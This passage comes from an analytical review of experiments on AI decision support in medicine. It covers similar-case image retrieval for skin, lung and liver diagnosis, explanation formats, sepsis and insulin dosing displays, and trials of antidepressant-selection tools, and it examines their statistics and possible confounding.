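Its large gain is partly due to the study's design. No group took the second test without retrieved images, so some of the improvement may come from practice, or from remembering lesions and thinking about them overnight. The mix of cases also contributed, because almost 80% of the test images showed ordinary moles. A reader who called everything a mole would have scored nearly 80%, far above the unaided average. Most of the improvement came from moles that readers had at first taken for something else. Correcting these mistakes is useful because it can spare patients an unnecessary operation, but Tschandl's batches,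 which had equal numbers of each diagnosis, left much less room for such corrections.

Radiologists have tested retrieval mainly on interstitial lung diseases, a large group of disorders that inflame and scar the lungs. Many are rare, and they can look alike on a CT scan. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), three novices and three residents read 50 scans without help and again two months later with a search tool. Eight radiologists read 108 scans for *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (2023), using retrieval for half of the readings. For *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025), Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues had two residents read scans of 28 patients, in two sets of 14, and recorded how an expert used the software.

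In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists graded liver cancers first without help and then with the five most similar slides.

| Readers | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 novices, lung CT | 30% | 85% |
| 3 residents, lung CT | 61% | 93% |
| 8 radiologists, lung CT | 35% | 42% |
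| 2 residents, lung CT | 36% | 46% |
| 4 pathologists, liver cancer | 51% | 81% |

Every group improved, but the gains vary greatly in size and two of them could be due to chance. For the eight radiologists, the p-value was 0.083, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The two residents both read the same 14 patients' cases twice, six weeks apart. Together they gave 10 correct answers out of 28 without the software and 13 with it, and all three extra correct answers came from one resident.

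Böttcher and colleagues emphasise a larger increase, from 35.7% to 53.6%. But the second figure comes from the other 14 patients, in a session where the residents could choose whether to use the software and did so for about half of the cases. Even this increase was not statistically significant, so the data do not adequately support their conclusion that the software improves accuracy.

The measured benefit also depends on what readers could use in the unaided session. Böttcher's residents could consult books and websites. In a study by Haubold's group, which Böttcher and colleagues summarise, residents had no source of information until they got the retrieval software, and their accuracy then rose significantly, from 18.4% to 33.6%. Comparing the software with no reference material overstates its benefit, because radiologists would normally look up a disease they don't recognise.

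That may be where retrieval is most useful. The eight radiologists read scans 31% faster with the tool, even though they searched for information more often (in 72% of readings, compared with 43% without it). Böttcher's residents spent half as long looking at the scan but more time on research, so their total time was about the same. In Tschandl's experiment, retrieval roughly tripled the time people spent on an image, but those participants were choosing quickly among seven named diagnoses and had nothing to look up.

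The lung tools do more than find similar scans. When a user selects a disease in the software that Böttcher's team tested, it displays similar scans along with a definition, typical signs, alternative diagnoses and common pitfalls. The tool with the largest gains in the table included a textbook and let readers narrow the search by facts such as whether the patient smoked. All of this together clearly helped novices, who went from 30% to 85%, but the similar scans may account for only a small part of that gain.

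### Looking at pictures or counting labels

Tschandl's and Gassner's teams both searched for similar images of skin lesions, but they selected which ones to show in different ways. Gassner's readers saw the six closest images, whatever their diagnosis. If five of the six were labelled "melanoma", a reader could take that as the computer's diagnosis without looking at the pictures. Tschandl's readers always saw four images of each diagnosis, so counting labels was useless and only the pictures could help.

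In Zurich, the most common label among the six similar cases was correct for 89.2% of the lesions, while the readers averaged 84.9%. Seven of the nine readers would have scored higher by always copying that label. Readers abandoned 20 correct diagnoses, 12 of them for a wrong answer that matched the majority label. The two readers who beat the majority label had also done best without help, so they may have noticed something useful in the pictures or known when to ignore the labels.

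*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested a display closer to Tschandl's. Sixteen orthopaedists first diagnosed X-rays on their own, then saw similar cases for each possible answer, but no AI verdict. The doctors, especially the less experienced ones, found the cases helpful and became more confident, but their accuracy did not notably improve.

The two experiments without a verdict found little or no gain in accuracy, while a large gain appeared where readers could count labels. The studies are few and differ in other ways, but they suggest that much of the benefit of "similar cases" may come from presenting the AI's answer in another form. That answer can be valuable, but it doesn't give a doctor an independent check on the AI. It is also quicker to take in as a probability, which Tschandl's participants absorbed in under five seconds.

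### A typical example next to the AI's diagnosis

Some systems give an explicit diagnosis and add a comparison image to explain it. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 specialists in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two.

Part of the study compared two kinds of explanation for the AI's diagnosis. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the system had found it similar to the patient's. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

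| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the advice was correct, physicians did clearly better with boxes than with comparison images. When it was wrong, they did slightly better with comparison images, but the difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error is at least ±8 percentage points. Over all cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with comparison images. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 75% of the time.

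The AI's stated confidence also varied. When its advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only at high confidence (80% to 94%), while radiologists did so only at low confidence (65% to 79%). High confidence and a precise box may have swayed the non-radiologists, while a vague comparison may have made the radiologists sceptical. But high confidence also came with a tighter box or a more classic example, so the effect of the number alone is unknown.

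The gaps were widest in two cases. Given correct advice, 64% of physicians with boxes recognised a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those with a comparison image. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. A fracture is easy to miss until somebody points to it, and an X-ray of another patient's broken rib doesn't show the doctor where to look on the current patient's X-ray. A comparison image may be more useful when the doctor can already see the abnormality and needs to know what it is.

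Boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong, so their advantage may come partly from physicians checking the AI less. Physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful and were about equally confident with either.

This result is evidence against using one hand-picked example as an explanation, but less clearly against retrieving similar cases. The comparison image always had the same diagnosis as the AI's advice, so it could never contradict that advice. A real search might return four images of pneumonia and two of another condition, which would give some reason to consider another diagnosis. The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so the comparison images may have been better or worse than no explanation.

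### What counts as an example

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The 11 studies of example-based methods had the most consistently positive results. Attribution methods such as heat maps appeared in 37 studies and often got good ratings from clinicians, but rarely improved diagnosis in the better studies.

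"Example-based" covers several quite different things in this review, and most of them would not show a doctor a similar past patient.

- A *counterfactual image* is an altered version of the patient's own scan, which shows the smallest change that would have led the model to a different diagnosis. Five studies used these.
- A *prototype* is a typical case, or part of one, that the model learned during training.
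- *Influence functions* estimate which training examples did most to produce a prediction. Those examples need not look like the patient's image.

The review's strongest evidence for the category comes from a randomised experiment with 118 participants, which found that counterfactual images led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two attribution methods. The participants were not medical experts and none of them saw a past patient's case, so the experiment offers very little support for retrieving similar cases.

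Cabitza's experiment is the review's main evidence on similar cases. Ud Din and colleagues describe its result as a significant improvement in accuracy, from 78.8% to 80.9%, but Cabitza's team saw no notable improvement. Either way, a gain of about 2 percentage points is small.

None of the other experiments described so far is among the 51. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned explainable AI together with surveys or questionnaires, and researchers who build image search tools often use none of these terms. The review therefore missed Tschandl's negative result as well as the positive ones from Zurich and the lung studies.

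Ud Din and colleagues judged 31 of the 51 studies to be at high risk of bias, a label they gave automatically to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. By that rule, Gassner's experiment (nine readers), the liver cancer study (four) and all three lung studies in the table above (six, eight and three) would also be at high risk. The two largest experiments with comparison images, with 302 and 220 participants, had the least favourable results for these images.

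Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases where the AI was wrong. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results, and one found no effect. Both positive studies came from Cabitza's research group and involved 16 and 10 clinicians. One used the similar cases already described, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both designs are promising, but 26 clinicians are too few to establish that examples protect against an AI's mistakes.

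### Explanations in words

Language models can explain a diagnosis in prose, and the format of that explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, with a short patient description and one or two scans. One group had no AI help. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The GPT-4 version was from early 2024 and is now well behind the best models.

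| Format | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Where the last column gives a range, the figure depends on whether the model's explanation was correct. For the list of five suggestions, the column shows how often radiologists gave the top one.

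Spitzer and colleagues argue that the step-by-step format helped radiologists to recognise the model's errors. It did so compared with the list of five, but not visibly compared with a plain diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with both. Some of the format's advantage probably came from better advice, because the step-by-step prompt led the model to one more correct diagnosis in 20. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the step-by-step argument, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. A separate analysis of all 20 cases, which adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured the step-by-step format. The model alone scored higher than every group of radiologists.

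The poor result for the list of five suggests that showing alternatives may not make clinicians think more widely. When the top suggestion was wrong, most radiologists gave it as their diagnosis anyway, although in three of those seven cases the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of others. Yet Tschandl's participants gained the most from a display that also listed alternatives. That display gave a probability for each of the seven possible diagnoses, whereas the language model's list only ranked its options. Tschandl's participants could therefore see how far the first diagnosis was ahead of the second.

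DHInsights reports on a dermatology experiment that, unlike Spitzer's, included similar cases. It compared similar images with explanations from a language model and with a plain prediction. Among lay people, the explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right, by 13.4%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by 21.1%. Similar images were less persuasive in both situations, so whether they are a better choice than explanations depends on how often the AI is right.

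### Which differences matter

Several differences between these experiments could explain why retrieval helped in only some of them. For the skin studies, the most plausible is whether the retrieved cases' labels together indicated a diagnosis, since both teams drew on the same archive. For the lung studies, the number of possible answers may matter more. Tschandl's participants chose from seven diagnoses shown on the screen, while Böttcher's residents had to name a disease unprompted, and the retrieved cases could remind them of one they hadn't considered. Readers with little experience of chest CT also had more to learn from each case than a dermatologist has from another picture of a mole.

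Practice is a less convincing explanation for skin images, because Tschandl's participants also answered twice and those who saw retrieved images did no better the second time. But they gave their second answer immediately, while Gassner's readers had a day to reflect and the novices in the lung study had two months to learn.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the pictures from the effect of their labels. Researchers could test this by giving some readers labelled pictures of the six most similar cases and others only a text summary, such as "five of the six closest cases were melanomas". If both groups improved equally, the pictures would be adding nothing. A third group could see the same six pictures without labels, and a fourth could see the network's probabilities as well as the pictures. The fourth group matters most in practice, because a hospital that installs a retrieval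 tool will probably also have a diagnostic AI and needs to know what the pictures add to the AI's diagnosis.

Such an experiment should include searches that return misleading cases. Tschandl's team tested misleading probabilities but not misleading similar cases, and Gassner's readers saw cases with a wrong majority diagnosis for only about one lesion in nine. Convincing lookalikes with the wrong label might mislead clinicians more than a wrong probability would, or a careful reader might notice that none of the six closely resembles the patient's lesion.

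The readers in Zurich and in Böttcher's study also worked without the patient's history. In a clinic, a doctor may know that a lesion has doubled in size since spring or that a patient with scarred lungs keeps pigeons, and can use this to reject a retrieved case that only looks similar. Knowing the history might also make retrieved cases unnecessary.

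## Do outcome forecasts and data on similar patients improve treatment decisions?

Treatment decisions in experiments rarely have a known correct answer, so most studies measure whether clinicians decide differently when they see the AI's information. Some measure whether the decisions are better by comparing them with a standard, such as a dose that specialists agree on. Only a trial that follows patients can show whether more of them recover.

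Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the next. For example, a forecast could change decisions by persuading every doctor to give less fluid, but patients would do better only if less fluid helps them.

### Advice with and without an explanation

In the 2023 study that included Ruth Silva's case, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients on screen while thinking aloud. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the rest were physicians in specialist training or advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The clinicians saw no AI advice for the first patient. For the second, they saw the AI Clinician's recommended doses in words, and for the third, they also saw a feature attribution chart. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation and a bar chart of five possible treatments. Each bar's length showed the AI Clinician's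 value for that treatment, and its colour showed how often past clinicians had chosen the treatment for patients in the same state.

The bar chart is the closest of these displays to an outcome forecast, because each value amounts to a prediction of 90-day survival. But the clinicians saw each value as a score, not as the percentage of patients who would live, and the chart didn't predict what would happen over the next few hours.

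On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with feature attribution than with the plain recommendation, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. Ratings also tended to be higher with the bar chart than with the plain recommendation, but that difference could be due to chance. However, the clinicians' reported confidence in their own choice of treatment did not differ significantly between displays. They also rated cases about one point harder with the bar chart than with no AI.

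The clinicians' decisions barely changed. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw, while those who saw no advice happened to choose it 33% of the time. With 24 decisions per display, that is about 10 decisions compared with 8. A study this small could easily miss a useful effect. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the bar chart from that of practice or fatigue.

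The advice may have led clinicians to depart from standard practice without adopting the AI's recommendation. Clinicians fully agreed with the majority of senior physicians in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it, though this difference was not significant. They departed from that majority in 36 AI-assisted decisions, but only six of those fully matched the AI's recommendation.

The recordings help to explain this. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

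| Behaviour | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and changed, rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it completely or not at all, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

One negotiator had no objection to the small dose of norepinephrine that the AI recommended, but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. This counts as disagreement, even though the patient might be on the recommended drug a few hours later. Agreement rates can therefore understate the influence of advice. There is no large hidden effect here, though, because the negotiators still made half of their decisions without any influence from the AI.

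The bar chart changed some decisions. One doctor wanted to give vasopressors, saw that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and gave fluid instead. Another learned that a higher score meant better outcomes and felt obliged to follow it, although nobody has tested the score in a trial. Others objected to seeing what their peers had done because they thought it would teach beginners to copy common mistakes.

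Eleven of the 24 said that they would want to examine the patient before deciding. For example, a doctor can raise the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood to the heart, and see whether the heart pumps more. This works as a small, reversible trial of giving fluid. To be useful, a forecast has to add to what the doctor can learn from this test and their own judgement. The AI Clinician had no access to the test result.

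### Forecasts from 100 similar patients

Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the whole approach, with outcome forecasts for each option, an indication of support, and data on similar patients. They argue that researchers have focused too much on whether clinicians accept or reject advice. They treat a display as a set of "reasoning cues", pieces of information that can each affect a doctor's thinking. Cues might include an unusual feature of the case, the risk under a particular plan, or the number of clinicians who chose that plan.

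The researchers used half of the records from 30,398 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis to train a neural network to restore deliberately corrupted records. This training produced an embedding, which the system used to find a new patient's 100 nearest neighbours.

On the most complete displays, a doctor selected a plan, such as diuretics with no change in vasopressors. The system showed how many of the neighbours who had received that plan had died in hospital. Another version instead showed how many were on vasopressors 12 hours later. The display also showed how many neighbours had received the plan and whether their risk differed significantly from the other neighbours'. If fewer than 10 of the 100 neighbours had received it, the system gave no recommendation.

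That threshold is a sensible precaution but a low one, because a death rate among ten patients is very uncertain.

The researchers first followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. The clinicians saw little use for AI help with routine steps, such as starting antibiotics, but they varied widely in how much fluid they gave and in how they withdrew treatment as patients improved. One clinician called the unit an "evidence-free zone". The researchers then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to treat four complicated cases while thinking aloud. Each physician treated one case without AI and each of the other three with a different display, out of seven displays.

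The AI displays had the clearest effect in the case of a man in his seventies. He was on several vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of the 12 decided to give them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

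A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. If it is real, the forecasts may have contributed little to it. Some of the displays gave no predicted outcomes for diuretics, and seeing the option on the screen was often enough to make a physician consider it, so a checklist might have had the same effect. The result also does not show that the decisions improved. The clinicians who treated the patient gave neither fluid nor diuretics, and nobody knows whether he would have done better with them.

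Forecasts helped some physicians choose between plans they were already considering. One physician compared doing nothing with giving diuretics, saw a lower predicted risk of death with diuretics, and chose them.

#### Rare plans

Seeing that a plan was rare strongly deterred physicians. In four cases, a physician proposed a plan, found that very few clinicians had followed it for similar patients, and backed away from it. One had wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, but then looked for another way to treat the excess fluid.

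This caution is understandable, but a rare plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Earlier doctors may have avoided it because it was dangerous or simply out of local habit, and the count of neighbours doesn't show which. A low count does show that the records contain little evidence about the plan, and a doctor can easily take that as advice against it.

#### Equal risks

When the display showed no significant difference between two plans, some physicians felt reassured and followed their usual practice. One concluded that any of the vasopressor options would have been fine.

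The data rarely justify concluding that the choice of treatment doesn't matter. Suppose 15 of the 50 neighbours who received a vasopressor died, compared with 20 of the 50 who did not. With so few patients, the difference between 30% and 40% is not statistically significant. Yet a treatment that really prevented ten deaths in every 100 patients would be one of the most important in intensive care. The problem is worse for plans that only ten neighbours received. If 27 of the other 90 had died, a standard exact test would not find a significant difference even if all ten had survived. Displaying an interval for the difference, which in the vasopressor example runs from about 29 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 9 more, would make it much harder to mistake uncertainty for evidence that the treatment has no effect.

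#### When the data run out

Physicians often found that the system had data on too few patients for the plans that interested them. One thought the interactive display could have been the most useful of all, but said "it just never really provided an answer".

The gaps could also influence a decision. Another physician wanted to give Richard Sullivan no fluid and stop his second vasopressor. The system had too little data to forecast the outcome of this plan, so the physician tried other combinations until one produced a forecast. The forecast favoured diuretics, and the physician adopted them and kept both vasopressors. This may have been the better treatment, but the physician dropped part of the original plan without seeing any evidence against it, partly because the display could only forecast outcomes for other plans.

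Such gaps are hard to avoid, because clinicians most want help with unusual patients, who have few similar past cases. The researchers picked cases that the network rated as unusual, then showed each display only for the two cases where that display had more complete information. Doctors who used a display for every difficult patient might therefore run into gaps more often.

#### Which outcome to forecast

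The physicians also disagreed about what the system should predict. One thought survival was the right outcome because nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another rarely thought about mortality in these patients and was more concerned with getting them off vasopressors. Others suggested the risk of needing a ventilator. Several preferred to give a small amount of fluid and watch the response before committing to a plan, and a forecast of death in hospital doesn't help much with that step.

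One display that led to careful checking contained no forecast. It showed that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, which can make fluid dangerous, although her latest heart scan was normal. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked into the contradiction, decided the valve problem had resolved, and judged she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre.

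### Why withholding treatment could look best

For two of the four patients, the plan with the most favourable results was to give neither fluid nor vasopressors. One of these patients, a woman, had low blood pressure, possible liver failure and no urine output. Many physicians disagreed with the system. One started a vasopressor because they suspected that her liver disease was damaging her kidneys and that she needed a higher blood pressure.

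Confounding is a likely explanation. The system compares neighbours who received a plan with neighbours who didn't, with no adjustment beyond the similarity of their records. Doctors at the bedside could see which patients were recovering and would have withheld treatment mainly from them. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when a policy of never treating appeared to outperform the doctors.

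The researchers' data preparation could have strengthened this effect. They removed the part of each record that followed an order for comfort care only, when doctors stop trying to prolong life. This was reasonable, because these patients' deaths would otherwise have made withholding treatment look more harmful. But it also meant that the untreated patients left in the data were mostly people who seemed well enough to go without treatment.

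When the forecast is the chance of being on a vasopressor 12 hours later, withholding the drug has a further advantage, because a patient who starts it now may well still be on it then, even if it is working perfectly. The forecast then partly reflects the treatment instead of the disease severity that the researchers meant it to represent.

Chance could also contribute, because the system compares several plans within a small group of patients. The study can't rule out that some of these patients would have done better with less treatment. But before anyone acts on such a forecast, the developers should check whether the advantage of withholding treatment shrinks when they compare only neighbours whose blood pressure was moving in the same direction. If it does, confounding probably explains at least part of the advantage.

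The physicians' scepticism guarded against misleading forecasts in these two imaginary consultations, but it works only when a forecast looks wrong. One physician was at first surprised that stopping both treatments had the best predicted outcome, then reasoned that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, in which case her sepsis might be mild. The physician still gave some fluid, planning to stop if the patient improved. This explanation was medically sound and may have been right, but an experienced doctor can find a plausible explanation for many forecasts, including those distorted by confounding.

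The forecast that favoured diuretics for Richard Sullivan came from the same calculation and may have the same flaw, since doctors tend to reserve diuretics for patients whose circulation can tolerate them. It looked reasonable, so physicians had less reason to question it. Several said they preferred statistics about real patients, which one called "true data", to a model's recommendation, but such statistics can also be confounded.

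Sivaraman and colleagues did not test whether any of their displays improved decisions. They suggest that future experiments remove one cue at a time from the same system to find out which cues help.

### Experiments with feature attribution

Some experiments have measured treatment decisions more precisely, but they mostly tested feature attribution, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

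In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients with no extra information, some with the doses the AI Clinician recommended, and some with those doses and a feature attribution. For other patients, the doctor saw a chart of the doses that clinicians had given to past patients in the same state, but not those patients' outcomes.

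The researchers compared the prescriptions with those of doctors who had no extra information about the same patients. The average difference in fluid was 70 millilitres per hour when doctors saw their peers' doses, 90 when they saw the AI's doses, and 85 when they saw the AI's doses with an explanation. Some difference is inevitable because doctors disagree with each other. Only the two AI displays had a statistically significant effect. This doesn't prove that an AI is more persuasive than colleagues, because the AI's doses differed from the peers' doses, and a suggestion close to what a doctor would prescribe anyway can't change the prescription much.

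Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. This weakens any evidence that relies on ratings, including the finding of improved opinions of the AI in the 2023 sepsis study. The diuretics result is somewhat stronger because it compares what physicians with and without AI considered, rather than relying on what they said about its influence.

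None of the sepsis studies could measure whether prescriptions improved, but an insulin study could, at least by comparing doses with those chosen by experts. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked three specialists to agree on insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight less experienced clinicians then chose doses for the same patients three times, with at least a week between rounds. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's dose in the second, and in the third also saw which measurements, alone or in pairs, had raised or lowered that dose.

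| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and feature attribution | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error was significantly lower with the explained advice than with no AI. Neither the change from no AI to the dose alone nor the change from the dose alone to the explained advice was significant, so the study doesn't show that adding the explanation helped. The clinicians saw the same cases in every round, and no group repeated them without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The benefit came mainly from the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience.

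Confidence rose at both steps, and both AI-assisted scores were significantly higher than the score without AI. When He and colleagues replaced the explanations in a further ten cases with scrambled ones that contradicted medical knowledge, the combined benefit in accuracy and confidence shrank or turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

Insulin dosing would be a good test of outcome forecasts, because nurses measure blood sugar several times a day. This study showed why the model recommended a dose, but did not forecast the patient's blood sugar on that dose or another.

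AICare comes closer to a forecast because it plots how a patient's predicted risk has changed from visit to visit, but it doesn't compare treatments. It also ranks the measurements that contributed most to the risk and adds a summary by a language model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested it with 16 participants from kidney and obstetrics departments, including nurses and medical students. Participants judged ten cases, five with the system and five without. They estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year or that a woman with a multiple pregnancy would give birth early, but did not choose a treatment.

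The participants' average confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and they found the work less demanding. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight participants, all from one kidney department. With AICare, 29 of their 40 classifications were correct (72.5%), compared with 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that was far from significant. The five senior clinicians did better with the system and the three juniors did worse, but these groups are much too small to support a conclusion about experience.

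More confidence may help even without a clear gain in accuracy, because a clinician who was right but hesitant may act sooner. But clinicians would also feel surer of their mistakes. A study would have to compare confidence in right and wrong answers to find out which effect is larger.

### Trials that followed patients

Better treatment decisions may still change patient outcomes too little for a trial to detect. Suppose 25% of patients with severe sepsis die, a display changes the treatment of one patient in five, and each change lowers that patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Overall mortality would fall by only 2 points, to 23%. A trial would need about 7,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

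Depression is an easier place to start because doctors can choose among many antidepressants, often have no strong reason to prefer one, and may wait weeks to see whether the chosen drug works. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a system that predicts a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. When the doctor is about to choose a treatment, the system shows these percentages, with the most promising treatment first. It lists treatments without enough data separately, with no percentage.

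The forecasts came from a neural network trained on 9,042 participants in 21 depression treatment studies. Trial protocols usually determine who gets which drug, so doctors' reasons for prescribing bias these data less than they bias hospital records, though patients may still differ between trials. On patients kept out of training, the network had an AUC of only 0.65, and it generally rated escitalopram above the other drugs.

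The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, to use the system or not, so that no clinician would treat some patients with it and others without it. All the clinicians received training in the treatment guidelines, and patients in both groups filled in the same questionnaires. Clinicians in the control group received the answers as documents, while those in the other group saw them in the system, along with the forecasts and automated guideline advice for each visit. They could prescribe whatever they liked. Interviewers who did not know which group a patient was in measured depression severity over 12 weeks.

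Twelve of the 42 patients in the AI group (28.6%) were in remission at the end of the study, compared with none of the 19 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and patients in the AI group also improved faster. The system caused none of the three serious adverse events. This is the most direct evidence that a display with a forecast for each option can help patients, but it is fragile for several reasons.

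The trial was small because it ran out of money after delays during the COVID-19 pandemic. If two of the 19 control patients had recovered, the same test would no longer have found a significant difference. A remission rate of zero is surprisingly low for patients whose doctors had the guidelines and regular questionnaires. If 15% of such patients normally recover within 12 weeks, a group of 19 would have no recoveries about 5% of the time. The true benefit is therefore probably smaller than 28.6 points.

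Some patients also shared a clinician, since only 27 clinicians recruited anyone, but the main test treated all 61 patients as independent. A few particularly good clinicians in the AI group could therefore have made the system look better. Only 68% of the AI group completed the 12 weeks, compared with 86% of the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. The analysis included only patients with at least two severity ratings. Counting the excluded AI-group patients as not recovered would lower that group's remission rate to 12 of 53, or about 23%, which is still well above zero.

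Even if the benefit is real, it may come from the system's guideline reminders rather than its forecasts. At every visit, the system also showed clinicians what the guidelines recommended for a patient at that stage, including the dose. Benrimoh and colleagues built it partly because doctors often don't follow guidelines on dosing and monitoring, so the reminders alone might have helped. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group of clinicians who use the same system with the forecasts switched off.

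#### A larger trial in depression

A much larger trial tested a tool called PETRUSHKA with 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK. According to the University of Oxford (2026), which developed it, the tool helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant by using AI to combine the patient's clinical and personal details with their preferences, particularly about side effects. The trial therefore tested personalised prescribing more broadly, not just the effect of showing a forecast for each drug.

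The main outcome was whether patients stopped their treatment within eight weeks for any reason. ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026) reports that 17% did so with PETRUSHKA and 27% with usual care, and that fewer patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects. This result is worthwhile because patients can't benefit from a drug they have stopped taking. If the result applies elsewhere, about ten patients would need to use the tool for one more to stay on treatment.

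The evidence on whether PETRUSHKA helps patients recover, rather than just stay on a drug, is mixed. ReachMD reports lower depression and anxiety scores with PETRUSHKA at 24 weeks. But according to Psychiatric News, assessors who didn't know which group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. The lower scores may have come from the patients' own questionnaires, and patients who know that a tool has matched a drug to them may feel more hopeful about it and more willing to keep taking it. Many results for the secondary outcomes were also missing.

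Asking patients what they wanted could by itself explain part of the effect. A patient who says weight gain would be intolerable and gets a drug that rarely causes it has a good reason to stay on it, whether or not the tool's predictions were correct. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive that separating these effects would take a much larger study with a different design, such as a factorial trial.

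A factorial trial tests two interventions at once by randomising each separately. A quarter of the patients would only discuss their preferences with the doctor, a quarter would only have a doctor who saw the forecasts, a quarter would have both, and a quarter would have neither. If patients did better with forecasts whether or not they had discussed their preferences, the improvement would be due to the forecasts.

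## Do clinicians notice wrong advice?

An explanation can make clinicians more accurate on average but worse at catching the system's errors. Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments and is right for 80 of 100 patients. Clinicians follow 70% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. They choose correctly for 56 patients by following good advice and for 6 by rejecting bad advice, or 62 in all. If an explanation makes all the advice more persuasive and they follow 85% of it, they choose correctly for 68 + 3 = 71 patients, but they catch only 3 of the system's 20 errors instead of 6. They do better only because they follow more advice from a system that is usually right, not because the explanation helped them check it.

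Researchers can tell whether clinicians notice wrong advice only if they know which advice is wrong and count those cases separately, as the skin-lesion and chest X-ray experiments did. For treatment advice, they have to either invent a drug whose effect they control or let a panel of specialists define the right answer.

### Recoveries that contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with physicians recruited online and analyses the answers of 223. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to an invented drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

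The patients' labels had no effect on their recovery. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered whether or not they took the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| Drug | Label | Patients who got the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
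|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
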